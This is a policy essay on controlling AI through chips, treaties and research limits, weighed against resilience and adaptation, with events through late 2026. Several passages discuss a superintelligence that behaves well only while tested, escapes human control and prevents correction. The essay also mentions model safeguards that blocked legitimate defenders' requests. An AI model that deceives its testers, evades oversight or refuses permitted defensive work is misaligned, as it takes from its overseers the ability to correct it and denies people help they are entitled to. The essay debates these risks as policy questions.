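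But chips with secure controls of this kind are not yet available. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developing chips able to withstand a capable state afraid of being caught would take two to five years, and a year later they knew of no significant progress. They therefore rely on inspectors first and leave remote control for later. A simple location check does exist. Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built software that could show which country a chip is in, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them*. But the software is optional, so an owner with something to hide is unlikely to use it, and Nvidia opposes a bill that would make location checks compulsory.

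### Hidden chips, scattered sites and absent states

The chips outside the system determine how quickly someone could break the rules. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations, on the optimistic assumption that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. They also estimated how soon governments could register clusters of each size.

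| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments could expect to register it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Clusters of around 100 to 1,000 chips are the most difficult case. They can reach the limit within weeks or months, and Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily anyone could find 1,000 hidden chips. At the prices they give, 100 H100s would have cost about $3 million in 2025. But a dangerous level far above the limit is much harder to reach. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 1,000 hidden chips about sixteen years, while 100,000 chips running at the same speed per chip could finish it in two months.

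Smuggling could supply a cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate. They argue that regulators can't ignore existing chips, even if new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system.

Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites, none large enough to attract attention. The MIRI draft treats chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, wherever they are, so its limits would still apply. But such a run is much harder to detect than to forbid, and Barnett calls progress in distributed training a serious challenge to any limit on large runs. Slower connections between sites waste some of the computing power, but an evader may accept that.

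Countries that stay outside the agreement could also catch up. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but without worldwide enforcement, they think the next competitor might take a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore denies AI chips to non-members. It also allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities that are building superintelligence. The threat of force would be least credible against a country with nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge in the draft's commentary that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

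Finally, the agreement was designed mainly to stop new training, and it works less well if existing models can do the forbidden research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing systems did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence much. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude led about a quarter of its AI research and development work. Even if that figure is too high, inspectors would now have to check what the models running in approved facilities were working on, which is much harder than checking whether the chips were training a new model.

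### What restricting research would cost

A ban on research into better training methods would restrict much more of ordinary life than a rule about data centres. Members of the MIRI agreement could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, so a lecture or a paper could be a crime. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but defend them as necessary in this case.

The United States has tried to restrict technical knowledge before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The United States also controlled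 exports of encryption as if it were a weapon until 1996, but the controls achieved little, as the failure to contain RSA shows. Nuclear secrecy began before most of the knowledge was public, a great advantage that secrecy about AI would lack.

The ban's scope is also hard to define. FlashAttention, one of the innovations on Barnett's list, reorganises a calculation inside the transformer so that chips waste less time moving data. A team designing drugs would want it as much as a team trying to build a superintelligence. Under the draft, officials would have to decide whether such a method improves AI in general, and a cautious official would have good reason to refuse permission. Officials could also block useful safety research in this way, although the draft lets the technical body make exceptions for safety tests.

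The number of people to watch depends on whom the authorities worry about. Scher and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, and that the top companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Watching them would be intrusive but feasible. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Berglas's small team of programmers would most likely come from this larger population, which no democratic government could follow closely. The restrictions would therefore work best against the companies and universities that make most discoveries, and much less well against a few people working in private. They might still slow such a group, which would have fewer published methods to build on.

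Any system that can track researchers and switch off computers could also help a government silence its opponents. This worry is stronger where courts and elections are already losing their power to restrain leaders. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since a private company that succeeded in controlling a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They also suggest safeguards, including narrow legal powers, openness about how officials use those powers, and shared international control.

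The case for these restrictions is stronger the sooner one expects superintelligence. Accepting some surveillance to prevent it may be reasonable if it is a few years away, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under the restrictions for decades to avoid a danger that might have been manageable by other means. The proposed safeguards depend on institutions that an authoritarian government would weaken first. The plan would also concentrate some power in two governments, one of which already censors its own citizens heavily, because they would decide what everyone else may study and build.

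### Where governments stood in December 2026

The best-known laws with compute thresholds impose duties on developers but do not forbid large training runs. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, so the law allows for *g* being greater than 1. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to publish safety information and report dangerous incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

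Export controls go further, but they are mainly meant to keep China behind and leave American companies free to train models of any size. They have changed direction several times. The United States began the controls in October 2022, tightened them a year later and announced a worldwide licensing system in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped that system before it took effect. In April 2025 it required licences for Nvidia's weakened H20 chip, and by July it had promised to grant them. AFP's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2025) reports that Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip about 18 months behind the company's best.

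US officials have considered applications for H200 exports case by case since January 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that the government takes 25% of the sales and that Nvidia must show there is enough supply for American buyers. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD to Chinese companies, according to licensing data described by Reuters. That exceeds the middle estimate of all chips smuggled into China through 2025, although some of the approved chips may not have arrived. Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying them.

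On 16 November 2026 the administration tightened the rules again. American chips that Chinese companies rented in other countries had been supplying an estimated 24% of China's AI computing power, according to a think-tank report cited in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. A foreign data centre now needs a licence to provide computing power above a set limit to companies based in China and some other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already have such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, because officials think smugglers are especially likely to use those countries.

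The new limit is still loose by MIRI's standards. On the assumptions in the table above, 750 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about sixteen days, and the draft agreement would require monitoring of anything above 16 H100s. The rule also exempts computing used for commercial recommendations, such as those on shopping sites. Mint quotes Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, who thinks even half-hearted enforcement would make a big difference. But the newspaper warns that the rule could start a rush to smuggle the affected chips into China. Congress may add the Chip Security Act, the bill on location checks, to the annual defence bill it expects to pass in December.

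While restricting China's access to chips, the United States has begun talking to China about the dangers of AI. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen later that month. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry has welcomed the dialogue and wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

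Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents rather than negotiated comprehensive controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, pointed out that even for a reporting system, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most that relations between the countries would allow, because China is still close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

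Scher and colleagues set out six stages from the present to a world that can build superintelligence safely. The second stage includes secure channels between American and Chinese officials and advance notice of large training runs. The agenda that Bessent described does not include advance notice. Limits on training would come in the third stage.

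## Whether temporary control is worth having

Hardware control can be worth having even if it will eventually lapse. People who expect it to lapse often conclude that it is futile, but that follows only if a delay must be permanent to have any value, which hardly anyone would accept in other matters. A flood wall that the river will one day overtop still gives a town time to move its houses uphill. It does much less for a town that stays where it is, so its value depends on what the townspeople do in the meantime and how long moving takes.

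### When a delay helps

Suppose that a dangerous system will exist in *s* years without any control, that control adds *d* years, and that people need *r* years of work to be ready for it. The work might be repairing software, stockpiling vaccines or learning how to make such a system safe. The delay decides whether they are ready in time if

*s* < *r* ≤ *s* + *d*

If *s* is 2 and *d* is 4, control determines whether people finish any preparation that takes more than two years and no more than six. They would finish a one-year job even without control, and control would not give them enough time for a ten-year job.

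Nobody knows *r* in advance, so a delay improves the chance of being ready. If *r* were equally likely to be anything from zero to twenty years, the four extra years would raise that chance from 10% to 30%. Even if time ran out, people would have had four more years of ordinary life, which was much of what Berglas hoped for. But if one year of preparation would have been enough, the delay would only have made people wait four more years for the benefits of AI, such as new medicines.

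All this assumes that the work continues at its normal speed under control. *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, disputes that for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Researchers in this field learn by trying ideas on real systems, and a pause would leave them without newer systems to use. If their work goes at a fraction *a* of its usual speed, they complete *a* × (*s* + *d*) years' worth before control lapses. In the example above, research at a third of its usual speed would produce two years' worth in six years, no more than without control. At any slower speed, the pause would leave people less prepared than if they had done nothing.

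As evidence, Belrose points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and relied mostly on theory. Belrose thinks this theoretical work did little good and spread some misleading ideas. But researchers would still have systems to study during a pause today, because Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models. These are far more capable than GPT-4, the best model available when Belrose wrote. Researchers could probably learn from them for some years, though nobody knows how much of what they learned would apply to much stronger systems.

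### A buffer for adaptation

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, values delay without expecting permanent control. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) responds to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists by guarding chips, weights and access. Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but she rejects nonproliferation, by which she means indefinitely preventing such abilities from spreading.

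Her reason is that a policy can target either the most capable systems of the day, which need enormous computers that are fairly easy to watch, or a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The cost of achieving a fixed ability keeps falling, so officials have to watch more people every year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Eventually anyone with a large enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

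She proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee the ability and ends when bad actors can get it. Governments can make the buffer end later by delaying the spread, perhaps by persuading companies to hold back open releases for a year or two. They can also make it begin earlier, without restricting anyone, by testing models and forecasting dangerous abilities sooner.

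A buffer helps only if people use it to prepare defences. In early 2025 OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun. One possible defence she listed was screening DNA orders. The stricter American screening policy takes full effect more than two years after OpenAI's statement and still leaves out private buyers. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models suggests that novices gained less from AI than she feared, so the slow response may have done no harm. But a government that needs more than two years to put a partial rule into effect would waste most of a short buffer.

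*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI through five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Controls on chips and models act on the first two stages, while adaptation takes those as given and acts on the other three.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make the attack harder to attempt by keeping its staff's contact details private, which the paper calls avoidance. It can also train staff to spot such emails and let very few people open sensitive files, which is defence. The third category, remedy, limits the damage once the criminal has got in. For example, the company might plant false documents on its servers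 so that whoever buys the stolen files can't trust them. For an attack on a power grid, remedies include backup generators in hospitals and rehearsals for restarting the grid.

As AI changes, society has to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that this can be slow, as when governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that some damage may be permanent if nobody stops it early, and learning from experience would then come too late.

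### The hacking models of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, one of the two models behind the jump in hacking ability in April 2026, provided a real test of an adaptation buffer. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to organisations that maintain widely used free software, rather than putting the model on general sale. They could then look for and repair flaws in their own programs before attackers had a comparable model.

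The model found flaws faster than maintainers repaired them. It found one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But when Anthropic announced the programme, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Some delay was inevitable, because people had to check each report, write a repair and make sure it broke nothing else.

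Anthropic's restraint alone could not keep the ability scarce, because OpenAI had GPT-5.5 in the same month. But neither company released its model's weights, so both could watch how customers used the models. The first serious open-weight competitor, Kimi K3, came a little over three months after Mythos Preview. It had part of the ability, but in the joint British and American tests it never gained full control through a browser flaw. By Barry's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag in hacking, an open-weight model would fully match Mythos Preview in October or November.

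Whether a few months is long enough depends on who is defending. A browser maker can send a repair to most of its users within days. A hospital may depend on old equipment that its staff can't easily update, and it may have no security team. Repairs can make things worse for users who are slow to install them, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses to get similar help.

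Restrictions also hindered the defenders at Hugging Face, because the closed models' safeguards blocked their requests for help. Wider access for vetted defenders might have avoided this, but Anthropic or OpenAI would have had to vet them beforehand.

The episode is a test of lead time more than of chip control. American export rules may have lengthened the lead by making it harder for Chinese companies to train a rival model, but nobody can say by how much.

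### Resilience or restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan think that if nonproliferation can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, preparing for that spread should come first. They made the general case a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they call the alternative "resilience", the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience includes much of what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation.

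Critics mainly object that nonproliferation makes society brittle. If safety depends on one choke point, a single leak or a cheaper way to train models can remove the protection all at once, and people who trusted it will have built few other defenses. Concentration is another weakness, because when many products rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds a flaw in one model can exploit it in every product that uses it. Computer worms spread this way in the 2000s, when most machines ran Microsoft Windows. Restricting the most capable models to a few companies also prevents outside researchers from studying them closely.

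They also ask where restriction would stop. As training got cheaper, a government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities scarce might ban open weights, then require approval for each new model, then limit where researchers may travel. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of odd inputs. Fuzzers work on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Software makers used them to repair their products, with the advantage of knowing their own code. For a while teenagers could bring down major websites, but governments did not have to ban the tools.

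The precedent is good for software but less good for biology, where a defender can't send everyone a repair overnight. Biological defenders would rely on the practical obstacles that an attacker still faces, and would screen DNA orders and track dangerous materials. These measures also control a scarce ingredient, but at a later stage than chip controls. They have a great advantage over chip controls because a better training method doesn't reduce the amount of DNA a virus needs.

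Brittleness is a strong argument against relying on control alone but a weaker one against having any, because a government can restrict chips and still help hospitals repair their software. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves regard export controls on chips as a modest measure, and they accept that testing models before release could give defenders time. Restriction and defence conflict over open models. Releasing weights lets more people build defences and reduces the power of a few companies, but nobody can take the weights back. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in *AI as Normal Technology* that promoting open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one is possible.

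Resilience also has a poor record so far. Its advocates admit that American governments have invested little in it, partly because it needs many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together. A ban on a product needs only a few officials. This may explain why governments find restriction tempting, but it also means resilience could remain a plan for years.

### When one failure is enough

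MIRI's researchers doubt that any amount of adaptation would be enough. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that defence would have to work against every catastrophic technology that AI might put within reach. Some of these, such as biological weapons, may be much easier to use than to stop, and threats of punishment don't deter a terrorist who expects to die. If there were ten such technologies, and defenders had an independent 95% chance of coping with each, they would have only about a 60% chance of coping with all ten.

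That argument concerns misuse, where defenders might survive a failure and do better next time. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about a superintelligence with goals of its own, which could prevent people from correcting their mistake. They think it would also find kinds of attack that nobody had prepared for. People need to know how to make such a system safe before anyone builds it, and they can't learn this by watching the first one fail.

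Much of the disagreement comes from systems that might escape human control, which Toner explicitly excludes from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of dangerous tools in the wrong hands but none of machines more capable than themselves. Under her distinction between targets, hardware control even has a better chance here, because building such a system would at first require the largest computers. That advantage would not last, because the level of ability at which a system becomes uncontrollable is presumably fixed too, and the compute needed to reach it would fall as it does for any other fixed level.

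Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the danger itself. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that organisations let machines make important decisions only after the machines have handled minor ones well. An organisation would stop using a system that broke the law to get paperclips quickly, long before that system could threaten anyone. They accept that a system might behave well only while people are testing it, but see this as an engineering problem that other AI systems can help to solve. MIRI's researchers would reply that a superintelligence could pass every test until it was strong enough to misbehave without being stopped.

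Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of catastrophe speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the risk is real but more evidence could settle it. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or not, and further observation settled which. If catastrophic misalignment is a risk of that kind, research could in principle show whether it is real, and a delay would provide time for that research. Narayanan and Kapoor would still object to forcing a delay on people who reasonably reject the danger.

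Some losses of control might be gradual enough for society to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues consider a society that hands more and more decisions to AI because each step seems efficient. Governments could require a person's approval for the most serious decisions, audit the systems and remove those that perform badly. These measures work as long as people notice the problem while they still have the power to act.

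Even the strictest advocates of control see value in a temporary pause. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the current race, though it might not be enough. They want the option of waiting for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might ask for several years of demonstrated success at alignment and wide agreement that the methods work. Scher and colleagues don't want to rely on AI systems to do the research quickly, since weaker systems may be unable to do it and stronger ones may not be safe to use.

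### Could a pause cause a sudden jump?

Some critics think a pause would do harm by creating an overhang. Belrose expects any realistic ban to cover AI training but not chip-making, because chips have many other uses. The computing performance a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the ban all at once, companies could put the whole improvement into their next training runs. AI would advance abruptly, and safety researchers would have little time to notice and correct problems.

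AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* examines when a pause would lead to a sudden jump in AI. The ban has to end suddenly or somebody has to evade it, and the builder has to be able to catch up quickly to where AI would have been without the pause. The largest training runs grow fivefold a year, so if builders can catch up completely, a three-year pause could end with a run 125 times larger than any before it. If growth instead resumes at its old rate, the first year brings the usual fivefold increase and AI stays three years behind where it would have been. The result would probably be somewhere in between. A very large run goes better when the builder has already done one a tenth of the size, and a company that hasn't been selling better models each year has less money to spend.

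Cost makes a huge jump harder still. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion. Scaling that up a thousandfold would cost at least $10 trillion. When Sam Altman of OpenAI sought $7 trillion for chips and data centres in 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. But the cost is mainly an obstacle for someone who still has to buy the chips. If companies kept buying chips during a pause to run existing models, they could later use those chips for training.

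People also disagree about how fast chips would improve. One reader of *Against argument from overhang risk* assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of graphics cards during a three-year pause, each four times as good as the last, so the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. Belrose's figure implies a factor of only about 2.3 over three years. The reader's assumption looks too fast, because Nvidia's generations have usually come about two years apart.

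History offers little support for a jump. Jeffrey Heninger looked for examples in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) and concluded that there were none. Discussion of the post turned up partial cases, such as land speed records, where there was some catching up but it did not last. Hard-drive prices didn't return to their old trend after the Thai floods either. None of these cases closely matches a worldwide ban on a technology that companies are desperate to resume developing.

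Even if builders caught up completely, AI would only jump to roughly where it would have been without the pause. But people would lose the intermediate systems, each of which might have taught them something about the next. Evasion is more serious, because a country that secretly used the accumulated chips while others obeyed the ban could end up alone with a far more capable system.

Limiting chip production, as Berglas's moratorium was meant to do, would reduce this danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if AI chips remain in existence, a country that decided to break the agreement could build a superintelligence quickly. They estimate that the same country might need a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the supply chain. Barnett and Scher cite a precedent from 1922, when the leading naval powers agreed in Washington to scrap some of their warships. The draft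 agreement still allows the chips, under inspection, because people want to keep using existing AI and governments are more likely to accept a treaty that permits this.

A limit on chips would not stop people from finding better methods, which could be the larger part of the overhang. Over five years, chips improving at Belrose's rate would provide four times as much compute per dollar, while methods improving threefold a year would cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of 243. Some of the improvement in methods would show up gradually in the small models that the rules allowed, but methods that help only in large runs would stay unused until somebody carried out a large run.

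The overhang objection is strong against a ban that covers only training and ends on a fixed date. It is much weaker against a ban that also covers chip-making and research and that governments lift in steps. But the second kind is much harder to agree on, and Belrose may well be right that a real government would choose something closer to the first.

### Acting before the harm is known

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can control it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a government could have set almost any rule for motor cars, but nobody could have foreseen what lead in petrol would do to children. By the time the evidence was clear, leaded petrol was in use all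 over the world, and removing it took decades.

Still, governments did remove it. Late control of cars was costly but possible because cars need fuel, which comes from refineries. Late control of AI through hardware may be impossible. If better methods have brought a dangerous ability within reach of ordinary computers, or someone has released the weights, the hardware that officials would have to restrict is already in millions of homes. Scher and colleagues add that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe when run, governments must control the running of models as well as their training, which is much more intrusive. Waiting for evidence of danger therefore reduces governments' ability to act on it.

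That is a reason to act earlier, but regulators would still be choosing a limit without knowing where the danger begins. Early controls, like technologies, can also become entrenched. An agency with the power to inspect every data centre would acquire staff, allies and a reason to continue, whatever the evidence later showed. Belrose fears that enforcing a worldwide pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

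Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. By that standard, a short pause looks better than releasing a powerful model's weights, since a government can lift a pause. Decades of restrictions on research would be harder to undo, because skilled people would leave the field and the institutions enforcing the rules would grow.

Barnett and Scher's proposal fits his advice better than an immediate ban would, although they expect that a ban will eventually be needed. They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development if they decide to. Governments could register chips and learn to verify what data centres are doing while companies continued to train models. This would cost far less than a halt and would preserve the option of halting for longer, but only while dangerous training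 needs chips that inspectors can find. People who distrust governments with such powers would also object to creating them in advance.

The off switch helps only if someone recognises the danger in time to use it. AISI measured the jump in Mythos Preview's hacking ability after Anthropic had trained the model, while Anthropic could still decide who would use it. If a system could act against its makers, a warning after training might come too late.
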